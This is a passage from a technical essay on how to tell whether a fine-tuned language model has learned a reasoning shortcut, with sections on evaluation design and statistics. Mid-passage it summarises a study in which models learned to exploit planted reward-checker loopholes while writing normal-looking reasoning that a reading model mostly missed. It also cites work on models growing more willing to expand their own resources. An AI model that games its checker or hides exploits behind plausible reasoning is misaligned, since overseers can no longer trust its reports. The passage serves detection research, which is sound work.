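| Llama-3.2-1B, before | 95% | 39% | 16% | 5% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, after | 98% | 90% | 87% | 60% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 100% | 75% | 70% | 62% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after | 100% | 98% | 98% | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before | 100% | 98% | 94% | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after | 100% | 98% | 95% | 88% | 75% |

All three models scored lower on longer problems than on shorter ones, but training improved their scores on the longer problems. Llama-3.2-1B gained 24 points on the longest problems. Without the scores from before training, the fall in its final scores from 90% to 27% as problems got longer might look like a sign that training had taught it a shortcut.

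SFT on worked solutions was less reliable. On the other two tasks, one of which is to work out which characters in a puzzle are lying, it sometimes made models worse at the harder problems than they were before training. Mordig and colleagues attribute this to overfitting or memorisation, but they did not test for a particular rule.

The order of the training problems made almost no difference. The three models in the table scored 28%, 87% and 76% on the longest problems with an easy-to-hard curriculum, and scored similarly with other orders. Liu and colleagues found that a curriculum helped much more in their self-training loops, so the effect may depend on the task and on how the training data are produced.

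### Small slips that multiply

Suppose a model follows the same intended procedure on short and long problems and gets each step right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it solves 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of five-step problems but only 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of 50-step problems.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate the number of steps at which a model's success rate falls to one half. For a step accuracy of p, that number is ln(0.5)/ln(p), or about 34 steps at 98% and 69 at 99%. The researchers then tested whether real models behave this way. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn, and the model had to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its attempts were still error-free.

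Earlier slips made later ones more likely. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell, and adding more errors lowered it further. Models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with errors in 3.1% of steps after a correct step and 8.9% of steps after a wrong one. That difference alone could arise because some problems are harder than others, but the errors Sinha and colleagues inserted show that mistakes can cause more mistakes.

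The shape of the accuracy curve is poor evidence for or against a shortcut. Llama-3.2-1B scored 90% on five-step problems. If it were equally likely to make a mistake at each step, it would have scored 81% on ten-step problems, but it scored 60%. The steeper fall could come from a shortcut, but it could also come from mistakes that lead to further mistakes.

Averaging can instead make accuracy fall more slowly as steps are added than a constant error rate per step would predict. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models arithmetic procedures with every step spelled out in the prompt. Average accuracy was 63% with five steps and 20% with 95. If the chance of error had been the same for every model and every step, accuracy would have dropped to about 0.02%. The average fell more slowly because it combined strong models with weak ones and easy operations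 with hard ones.

Even a good fit to the formula for independent errors can mislead. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading 2025 models on adding numbers of up to 100 digits without tools. Many errors occurred at "close carries", columns that add up to 9 or 10, where the model wrongly carried or failed to carry. The chance of a correct answer roughly followed (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of close carries, so the paper concludes that these errors are mostly independent accidents.

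But the one-column carry rule described earlier would produce a similar curve. It fails when two digits add up to 9 and a carry arrives from the right, which happens at about a quarter of close carries in random sums. Accuracy would therefore fall roughly as 0.74ⁿ, even though the rule is deterministic.

A better test is to give the model the same problem many times, since accidental slips vary between attempts while the carry rule gives the same wrong answer each time. The attempts need some random sampling or small changes in wording, because a model that always picks the most likely token will repeat its slips too.

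If the model writes out its steps, a developer can also look for the first wrong one. Panda and colleagues did this by checking each step against the model's own earlier values. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% in five-step procedures to 28% in 95-step ones. Most first errors were arithmetic slips, but the share that came from using the wrong value or skipping a step rose from 22.5% to 36.3%. A skipped step could be an accident or a habit, so the developer still needs to check whether the model skips the same kind of step every time.

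### Answers cut off by a length limit

Harder problems usually need longer solutions, so a limit on output length affects them most. *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to solve puzzles about strings of bits. Its accuracy was 96.13%, and in 30 of its 62 failures it reached the limit of about 7,500 tokens before giving an answer. Those puzzles needed the most backtracking, so part of any decline in accuracy on harder puzzles would have been due to the limit.

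The effect can be much larger. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% when it used about 6,000 tokens per answer and 53.5% with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

Limits on output length do not always explain why a model fails on hard problems, as a dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows. Moving n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight discs. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at about eight discs, counting a single wrong move as failure. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed the collapse to limits on output length, but acknowledged that most models failed well before reaching them and seemed to stop early. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) split the puzzles into smaller parts and still found failures.

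Slips may account for some of the remaining failures. A model with a 99% chance of getting each move right would complete all 255 moves only 8% of the time.

To check for truncation, a developer can count the unfinished answers and rerun those problems with a higher output limit. Scoring only the finished answers is less informative because they tend to come from easier problems. If the model finishes well below the limit and is still wrong, the limit was not the cause. Panda and colleagues reran unfinished answers with the longest output each model allowed, but 43.1% of the wrong outputs on 95-step procedures still had no readable answer.

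### Written reasoning that disappears

Many models now write their reasoning in a separate block before the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain no such block, so a model can learn to leave it out. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) measured how often this happens in four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA on chemistry questions whose answers included a short explanation but no reasoning block.

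On new chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B no longer produced any complete reasoning blocks, but their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. A developer who looked only at the chemistry scores would have thought the run was successful.

The loss also spread to mathematics. After the chemistry training, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete reasoning block for 60% of GSM8K problems. Its accuracy was 98% on those problems and 80% overall, which implies about 53% on the rest. If the model had learned a faulty rule that it also followed in its written reasoning, we would expect more errors on the problems with complete blocks.

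Comparing the model's accuracy on answers with and without written reasoning is an imperfect test, because the model may have kept writing its reasoning mainly on easier problems. A more direct test is to start the reasoning block for the model and let it continue. If accuracy then recovers on the problems it had got wrong, the missing reasoning was the cause.

Small details of the training data's format made a large difference. When examples lack reasoning, developers can include an empty reasoning block or leave the block out. Llama-R1-8B still wrote out its reasoning on all the GSM8K problems after training with an empty block, but on only 58% after training without one. Qwen3-8B did better without the block. Excluding the empty block from the training loss also helped most models, because training no longer rewarded them for leaving it empty.

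A fine-tuned model can both stop writing out its reasoning and learn shortcuts. Once it stops writing its steps, it answers directly, as the chained-arithmetic models did, and those models easily learned shortcuts. If users will ever see direct answers, a developer who restores the written reasoning should therefore also test the model without it.

### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often fine-tune a model on solutions from a stronger one, which is called off-model SFT. This can reduce accuracy on long mathematics problems, even when the training data are ordinary chat. Accuracy on short multiple-choice questions may hardly change. The damage resembles the effect of a learned shortcut because it grows with the amount of reasoning a problem needs.

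A likely explanation is that the fine-tuned model copies the other model's style of reasoning without being able to use it well. Its earlier training made it good at reasoning with its own habits, such as how it lays out equations or checks a result.

The effect varied widely between models in Twist and colleagues' results. As an alternative to data without reasoning, they trained the same four models on reasoning written by GPT-5 mini. Llama-R1-8B then wrote complete reasoning on nearly every problem in all three tests, while Olmo-3-7B did so on only 22% of GSM8K problems. Olmo had written complete reasoning on 80% of them after training with empty reasoning blocks, so training on GPT-5 mini's reasoning left it with less complete reasoning than training on none. Most of Olmo's incomplete reasoning ended before the length limit.

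A developer can check for this kind of damage by briefly training the model on answers it wrote before the fine-tuning, using prompts unrelated to the hard problems. These answers teach it nothing new about the task, so if its accuracy on hard problems returns, it still had the ability but had stopped using it. Recovery does not completely rule out a shortcut, because the extra training could also weaken a recently learned rule, so it also helps to check whether the earlier wrong answers matched the suspected shortcut.

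### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also erase a skill that the hard problems need. The first check is to test the model as it was before fine-tuning on the same problems. If it could not solve them either, forgetting does not explain the failure.

If a model could solve the hard problems before fine-tuning but no longer can, it may have forgotten its older method, or a shortcut may have replaced it. In Jin and colleagues' card game, a model that had forgotten how to find unusual equations would also do worse on hands without face cards that require such equations, and probably on other arithmetic puzzles, whereas a habit of reading kings as 10 would affect only hands with face cards.

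Another test may be possible for models trained with LoRA. Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced forgetting by shrinking the strongest intruder dimensions in the weights. If the same change restored accuracy on the hard problems, forgetting would be the more likely cause. But a shortcut might also depend on those dimensions, and nobody seems to have tried this on a model with a known shortcut.

### Cutting the reasoning short

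The checks so far mostly rule out other causes. Finding out when a model settles on its answer can give more direct evidence. If the model can already give that answer after a tenth of its written reasoning, the rest was probably unnecessary.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned this idea into a test called TRACE. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a full solution.
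2. The tester cuts the reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately each time.
3. For each cut, the tester estimates the average reward that the answers receive. In mathematics, this used five sampled answers.
4. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept.

Here is an invented example with five cuts:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
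|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that needs its reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Model with an easier route | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |

TRACE treats a response as suspicious if its score is higher than the average for the model before reinforcement learning. Like TRACE, Yu and colleagues' CIR uses shortened reasoning, but it compares each early answer with the model's own final answer. TRACE uses the reward instead, so it still works when a model can exploit the checker with several different answers.

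To test TRACE, Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in the training data. In one version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. The models learned to exploit both loopholes while writing reasoning that looked normal. In one test on mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, TRACE identified the responses that relied on the planted answer with an F1 score close to 1, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1.

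The method can also help find an unknown loophole. When the researchers grouped responses by score and asked a language model to compare the groups, it spotted the problem numbers. These were simple loopholes the researchers had planted, so real ones may be harder to find.

TRACE has several blind spots:

- **No written reasoning.** One small model learned to exploit the code checker without writing any reasoning, which left nothing to cut.
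- **Answers that are easy to guess.** On multiple-choice questions, a model can often give the right answer early without a loophole.
- **Unnecessary reasoning.** A model may solve an easy problem properly in its activations and then write a long explanation. This raises its score too.
- **A shortcut in the starting model.** If the model already used the shortcut before training, the threshold will be too high.

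More seriously, a low TRACE score doesn't rule out a reasoning shortcut. TRACE detects answers that come too early, but a shortcut can take as many written steps as the intended procedure. A model that treats every king as 10 still has to search for an equation, so it may not have an answer until the end.

Changing what a reasoning step contains can reveal more than removing the step. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve equations. A version that wrote the current equation after every operation scored 97.3%, while one that wrote only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", scored 58.7%. A model trained to answer with no steps scored 56.4%, so writing the operations alone barely helped.

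The researchers then inserted random operations, such as "add 5 to both sides", into the reasoning. A model that works step by step has to undo the operation before it can finish. The version that wrote every equation often failed to recover, while the version without equations was more likely to reach the right answer. Up to 35% of the correct answers from the version without equations followed incorrect steps, compared with at most 3% for the other version. A model that still answers correctly after a step is changed may therefore be ignoring its steps.

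The more faithful version's accuracy was fairly stable up to 12 operations, the length of the longest training problems, and fell beyond that. Nadgir and colleagues had good evidence that this version was using its written steps, so its decline on longer problems is a clear example of a model failing without relying on a shortcut.

### Probing for the shortcut

A probe can show whether a model's activations contain the feature that a suspected shortcut would use. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) also tried to predict whether the model relies on that feature.

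Singh fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 3 1B to classify text, with a misleading cue in up to 99% of the training examples. In one experiment, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". In the third, the cue was word overlap in MNLI, which caused the BERT failures described earlier.

At each layer, Singh fitted one probe for the correct label and another for the cue. Each probe has a direction, w_label or w_cue, along which it separates the two classes. The measure of entanglement is

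|cos(w_label, w_cue)|,

which is 0 when the directions are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. A high value suggests that the model represents the cue in nearly the same way as the answer.

The capitals had the strongest effect. Llama's accuracy on ordinary text was 49.0% when 99% of training examples contained the cue, compared with 93.2% when none did. Gemma's was 60.2%, compared with 91.8%. Entanglement in the deeper layers rose early in training and stayed high, ending at 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma in the runs Singh used to test remedies.

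The probe could easily detect the speaker labels, but entanglement ended below 0.01 in both models. Singh concludes that a model can represent a cue without relying on it to answer. This is true in general, but Llama's results are a poor example. Its accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower without the speaker labels than with them, twice the gap for word overlap, where entanglement was higher. Llama clearly relied on the speaker labels, and the entanglement measure did not detect this.

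Singh also added a penalty for entanglement during training. This experiment should give stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes the representation and then measures the effect. Accuracy without the cue improved when the cue was capitals or word overlap, but not when it was speaker labels. However, the reported gain was exactly 10.0 points in all four successful comparisons, which is an unlikely coincidence, so the result needs replication. The study also used one seed, and the probes for the reviews relied on only 100 examples.

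To probe for a reasoning shortcut, a developer first has to guess the rule and then choose problems where it gives a different result from the intended procedure. In chained arithmetic, for example, the probe could look for the total a model would get by adding up the numbers and ignoring the variables. Finding that total in the activations would support the suspicion, but the developer would still need activation patching to show that the model uses it. If the probe finds nothing, the model may be using a different shortcut or storing the total in a form that a simple probe can't read.

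## An evaluation that would reveal the shortcut

A test can reveal a shortcut only if it has enough problems on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer and the tester scores those problems separately. Most benchmarks don't meet these conditions. Their test problems come from the same source as their training problems, and testers usually report one average score.

### Why common benchmarks miss the problem

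Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much a model would gain from training on the test problems themselves. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another copy, the oracle, on its test problems. They then ran both copies on the test problems and calculated the Oracle Performance Gap,

OPG = (A_oracle − A_train) / A_oracle,

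where A is accuracy. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepScaler is a collection of mathematics problems, and HeadQA consists of questions from medical exams.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training problems | Trained on test problems | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.1% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.2% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.7% |
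| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.5% |

Training on the test problems gave almost no advantage. The gap was also small for Llama-3-8B and for a second reinforcement learning algorithm.

SFT produced gaps of 5% to 36%, but these are harder to interpret. On MATH, the 7B model scored 64.2% after SFT on the test problems and 42.0% after SFT on worked solutions to the training problems. Both scores are below the 68.8% it started with, so the gap partly reflects how much each version of SFT weakened the model.

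Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen test problems are no longer a sufficient measure of generalization for reinforcement learning. The results more firmly support the narrower claim that whatever the model learned works equally well on both halves of a benchmark. This could happen whether the model learned the intended procedure or a shortcut that works throughout the benchmark.

To look for differences hidden by the average scores, they sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate copy of the model on each level. The five 7B copies averaged between 78.6% and 80.1%, but their scores on level 5 ranged from 52% to 64%. But the copy that scored 64% had trained on those same level 5 problems. On a separate test set, level 5 scores ranged only from 47.5% to 55%. These scores differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which implies about 40 problems per level and a margin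 of error of about 15 points.

The 3B copy trained on the easiest level scored 97.5% on level 1 and 32.5% on level 5, the latter up from 22.5% before training. Training on easy problems therefore seems to have helped with the hard ones. Chen and colleagues, however, interpret the gap between the two levels as a sign of shallow heuristics that fail on harder problems.

They also ran a counterfactual test, in which each problem states a false rule that the model has to follow. In one problem, the rule is to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing. Under that rule, (3x − 2)/(x − 2) equals 3 when x is 0, but the model gave the usual answer, 1. The 7B model trained on MATH scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the counterfactual ones. Without a score from before training, the test can't show that reinforcement learning caused the failure. The wrong answer is still informative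 because it is the one the familiar rule would give.

Harder benchmarks alone don't reveal shortcuts. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for correct answers that models reached by guessing, numerical search or other methods that skip the intended derivation. The rate of such answers rose from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on HLE, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions. A test therefore needs hard problems on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

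### Writing the shortcut as a program

Lin and colleagues' chained arithmetic problems are a good example because a program can generate any number of them. In "a=6+2, b=3−a, c=4+b, c?", the correct answer modulo 23 is 22. The suspected shortcut is to add up the numbers and ignore the variables.

That description is still too vague to test, because a model could treat the minus sign in "3−a" in two ways. If it drops the sign along with the variable, it gets 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15. If it reads "3−a" as "a−3", it gets 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. Writing the shortcut as a program forces the developer to choose, and it gives an exact prediction for every problem. The version that drops the sign is very short:

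```python
def shortcut(numbers):  # each number keeps the sign in front of it
    return sum(numbers) % 23
```

A developer can test both versions on the same model answers. The rest of this example uses the version above.

### Matched pairs at five levels of difficulty

In the simplest matched pair, the two problems are identical except that one has "b=a−3" and the other has "b=3−a". The shortcut solves only the first. But a model might fail the second just because it is bad at subtracting variables.

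A better pair has the same structure in both problems:

- **Shortcut-solvable:** a=6+2, b=3−a, c=b+20, d=4−c. The correct answer is 12, and the shortcut also gives 12.
- **Shortcut-breaking:** a=6+2, b=3−a, c=b+19, d=4−c. The correct answer is 13, but the shortcut gives 11.

The shortcut uses the wrong sign for the numbers in the equations for b and c. In the problem that the shortcut can solve, those numbers are 3 and 20, which add up to 0 modulo 23, so the wrong sign makes no difference. A model that has trouble subtracting variables should do about equally badly on both problems, while a model that uses the shortcut should solve only this one.

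With fewer than four steps, this coincidence requires a 0 somewhere in the calculation, which makes the problem easier. If training covered problems of up to five steps, suitable levels would therefore be four to eight steps, with two levels within the training range and three beyond it. Where difficulty is harder to measure by counting steps, as in word problems, a developer could estimate it with item response theory.

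Each level has two cells, one for each kind of problem. The cells should have the same mix of equation orders, variable subtractions and correct answers. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy could come from one of those features.

A program should check that the shortcut works on one problem in each pair and fails on the other, because language models are unreliable at writing such pairs. *SenseMath* (2026) tested whether models could write two similar arithmetic problems, one with a number-sense trick that saves work and one without. In 33% to 62% of cases, depending on the model, the problem that was supposed to have the trick lacked it.

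### Testing the base model and every round

The evaluation should give the same problems to the base model (the model before fine-tuning) and to the model from every later round, with several checkpoints per round and several seeds. The base model's prompt needs to explain the modulo-23 rule and include a few solved examples. Without them, the base model may score low only because its answers are in the wrong form.

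If a model can write out its reasoning, the developer should test it both with and without written steps, because the results can differ greatly. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and measured how often it declined chances to expand its own resources or access. With written reasoning off, the model declined 30.4 percentage points less often when 75% of the advice was harmful than when all of it was correct. With reasoning on, the difference was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

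This experiment concerned a model's disposition rather than its arithmetic, but written steps could hide a reasoning shortcut in the same way. The shortcut would appear when a user turned reasoning off to save time or when a later training round removed the written steps.

### Measuring the shortcut gap

At each level of difficulty, the shortcut gap is

G = A_solvable − A_breaking,

where A is accuracy on each kind of problem. The effect of fine-tuning is the change in this gap, G_tuned − G_base.

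Results from Matton and colleagues show why the base model's gap matters. In one task, six models judged whether a mathematics solution was correct, given a prompt that included the user's opinion. The researchers fine-tuned the models on data in which the opinion was strongly linked to the right judgment, then tested them with the link reversed. The average AUC was between 0.06 and 0.08, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the models were mostly following the user's opinion. But the same models scored 0.11 without fine-tuning, so they already tended to follow the user's opinion before they were trained on this data.

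In another task, the models had to tell attorneys from paralegals, and the misleading cue was gender. When the link between gender and occupation was reversed, average AUC was 0.76 without fine-tuning and 0.27 to 0.38 after it. This is much better evidence that fine-tuning taught the models a shortcut.

The base model is a poor reference if it can hardly do the task. If it gets about 4% of both kinds of problem right by guessing, its gap will be close to zero whatever rule it tends to use. The developer should then also compare against a copy of the base model fine-tuned on the same amount of data, but with data in which the shortcut often fails. Kaplan used a similar comparison to separate the effect of harmful advice from the effects of fine-tuning in general.

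### Counting the shortcut's answers

A gap shows that one kind of problem is harder for the model, but not which rule the model is using. To identify the rule, the developer counts how many of the wrong answers to shortcut-breaking problems equal the shortcut's answer. Modulo 23 there are 22 possible wrong answers, so a random wrong answer matches the shortcut's about 4.5% of the time.

This count is very sensitive. If the model gets 195 of 390 problems wrong, chance alone would produce about nine matches, and would produce 20 or more in fewer than one in 1,000 tests.

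A model's wrong answers are not spread evenly over the 22 possibilities, since it may often be off by one or repeat a number from the prompt. To allow for this, the developer can compare each wrong answer with the shortcut's answer to a different problem. The share that match is a more realistic estimate of the chance level.

The gap and the count should also agree. Suppose a model uses the shortcut on a share q of problems and is equally accurate on the rest in both cells. Its gap will then be q, and it will give the shortcut's answer to about the same share of shortcut-breaking problems. If the gap is 50 points but the model gives the shortcut's answer to only 5% of those problems, it is probably not using this shortcut.

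Even a model that relies on a shortcut will not always give the shortcut's answer. In Yang and colleagues' six planted-shortcut experiments, between 80% and 100% of the wrong answers matched the shortcut's answer.

### How many problems to use

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of problems needed to detect a difference δ:

n = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² V / δ².

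For a test at the 5% level that detects a real difference 80% of the time, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. V is the variance of the difference for one pair. Near 50% accuracy, each answer has a variance of 0.25. If the answers are independent, V is 0.5 for the gap between two cells and 1.0 for the change in that gap from the base model.

| Difference to detect | Problems per cell, gap in one model | Problems per cell, change from base model |
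|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 196 |
| 10 points | 392 | 785 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |

A developer therefore needs about 390 problems per cell to detect a 10-point gap, and about 785 to detect a 10-point change from the base model. With five levels and two cells per level, 785 per cell comes to 7,850 problems. Generating that many short problems is practical, but paying people to write them could be expensive.

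Using matched pairs can reduce the number of problems needed. For example, if the scores within each pair had a correlation of 0.3, about 275 pairs would be enough to detect a 10-point gap. Asking the model each question several times also helps, but when problems are free to generate, adding new ones is usually a better use of the same computing time.

If the tester writes each of 390 problems in five ways, the test still has only 390 independent items. Miller found that accounting for similar grouping in DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, tripled the standard error.

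Testing five levels separately also increases the chance of a false alarm. If there is no real gap at any level, at least one of five independent tests at the 5% significance level will show a significant gap about 23% of the time. Using the 1% significance level for each test solves this, but raises the number of problems needed to detect a 10-point change from 785 to about 1,170. When *evalci* (2026) applied such a correction to a public comparison of models, a third of the differences between neighboring ranks were not statistically significant.

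### Interpreting the results

The numbers in this table are invented. Each pair of percentages gives accuracy on problems the shortcut can solve, then on problems where it fails, all at the same level of difficulty.

| Base model | Fine-tuned model | Wrong answers that match the shortcut | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% | 95% / 94% | 5% | The model does not use this shortcut at this level |
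| 30% / 30% | 95% / 40% | 92% | Fine-tuning taught the shortcut |
| 80% / 35% | 95% / 50% | 90% | The base model already used the shortcut, and fine-tuning did not change the gap |
| 30% / 30% | 60% / 59% | 5% | The problems are hard for another reason, such as slips or a length limit |
| 30% / 30% | 95% / 40% | 5% | The model uses a different rule, or the pairs are not equally difficult |

If the gap on four-step problems stays near 2 points from round 1 to round 4 while the gap on eight-step problems grows from 5 to 50, the model is probably falling back on the shortcut when a problem is too long for its usual method, and doing so more often after each round. An in-distribution test made up mostly of short problems would show almost no change.

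### Positive controls

If a test finds no gap, either the model does not use the shortcut or the test can't detect it. A positive control, which is a model deliberately trained to use the shortcut, helps tell these apart.

In chained arithmetic, the developer can set the strength of the shortcut by choosing the share of training problems on which the shortcut gives the right answer. For example, the developer could train four copies of the model, with this share set to 50%, 75%, 95% and 100%. All the labels stay correct, and each copy trains on the same number of problems of each length. If the test works, the gap should generally grow as this share increases.

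A copy might still learn the intended procedure from these data, so the lack of a gap would be ambiguous. The developer can resolve this by training another copy on the answers the shortcut produces, including the wrong ones. If that copy learns to reproduce them, it should solve nearly all the shortcut-solvable problems and almost none of the shortcut-breaking ones.

The developer can also check the analysis without any training. They take the answers of a model that does well on both kinds of problem and replace a random 10% of them with the shortcut's answers. The analysis should then show a gap of about 10 points.

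Kaplan used a graded series of this kind, in which harmful advice made up from 0% to 100% of the training data. With written reasoning on, the test did not detect the change until the share reached 90%, even though it could usually detect differences of about 3 points. A developer who ran only the 100% control would have learned that the test could detect an extreme case, but not that it missed a copy trained on 75% harmful advice.

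The test also needs a negative control, in which the true difference is zero. Kaplan sampled each of 40 model configurations twice and compared the two sets of answers. On the main measure, the 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. For chained arithmetic, the equivalent is to test one model on two independently generated sets of problems.

A planted shortcut may be easier to find than one a model learns on its own, so passing these controls shows only that the test can detect this rule at a particular strength.

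### New problems for every round

Test problems lose their value once they influence training. A training loop that generates its own problems may reproduce some of the test problems. A developer who sees the model fail on one type of problem may add similar ones to the next round of training. The model might then learn to handle that type as an exception while keeping the shortcut everywhere else.

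The developer should therefore generate a new test set after each round of training, using the same settings and a new random seed. The base model and the models from earlier rounds should also be tested on the new set, because comparing round 3 on one set with round 2 on another would add noise. A program can remove any problem that overlaps with the training data, including those that share only their first few steps with a training problem, as in Lin and colleagues' study.

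Choosing checkpoints by their test scores tends to make the reported scores too high. With 390 problems and a true accuracy of 50%, a score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be almost 5 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues chose checkpoints this way for the separate test set in their difficulty experiment, so those scores are probably somewhat inflated.

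A developer can still reasonably use shortcut-breaking problems to choose a checkpoint, because the wrong checkpoint may score best on ordinary held-out problems. The developer needs a separate set of shortcut-breaking problems for that choice and should generate the final test set only after making it.

### Shortcuts that nobody has thought of

The main objection to this kind of test is that it finds only the shortcuts the developer already suspects. A model could pass the whole grid while using a rule that gives the right answer to both problems in every pair. Three other methods can help, though none fully answers the objection.

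One such evaluation tests a model on entire families of problems that were kept out of training. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) studied models that manage prepared actions, such as purchase orders. When a condition for an action fails, the model should withdraw the action unless a backup condition still supports it. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-3B's overall agreement with the correct policy well above that of models without this training. But the copy trained on scenarios without backups wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had support. Copies trained on a richer set of scenarios, including some with backups, each made this mistake at most once.

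This pattern fits a simple shortcut of withdrawing any action linked to a failed condition. Finding the failure required including scenarios with backups in the test, but not writing the shortcut as a program. Abouzahra trained only one copy of each kind. The held-out families were also not a completely independent test because, as Abouzahra acknowledges, the training data were developed alongside earlier evaluations.

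A tester can also change a problem in ways that should not affect its answer. In chained arithmetic, this could mean renaming the variables, reordering the equations or adding an equation that the question does not depend on. Reordering would not expose a model that just adds up the numbers, but adding "d=a+7" to a question about c would, because the model would include the 7 in its total. The model could also answer wrongly because it had never seen an unnecessary equation, so the tester should check whether the answer is too high by exactly 7.

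The tester can also look for patterns in the errors. Lin and colleagues found the problem with subtracted variables by sorting errors by equation structure. A program could extend this by generating 1,000 simple rules and comparing their predictions with the model's wrong answers. With 195 wrong answers, the best of 1,000 rules unrelated to the model's errors would match about 10% of them by chance, so a rule that matches 40% would be worth testing on new problems.

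If the model writes out its solutions, another language model can help sort them by method. In *SenseMath*, most models were 91% to 100% accurate at recognising whether a solution had used a shortcut. They were much worse at judging in advance whether a problem allowed one. Qwen3-8B, for example, accepted 98% of the problems that allowed a shortcut but rejected none of those that didn't.

*SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) used a language model to label the methods in solutions to 115 difficult mathematics problems and to simple and hard variants of each. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the simple variants and 84% of the hard ones. Its mix of methods diverged from the original by an average of 0.043 on the simple variants and 0.066 on the hard ones. So the model was not just repeating its original approach, although a different approach is not necessarily the right one. If accuracy fell on a set of variants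 while the methods stayed the same, testers would have good reason to look for a shortcut there.

A developer who finds no gap can still report how large an undetected gap could be. With 785 pairs, accuracy near 50% and a measured gap of zero, the 90% confidence interval is about 4 points in each direction. Under the simple model above, this makes it unlikely that the model uses the suspected shortcut on more than about 4% of problems at that level, though it could use other shortcuts more often.
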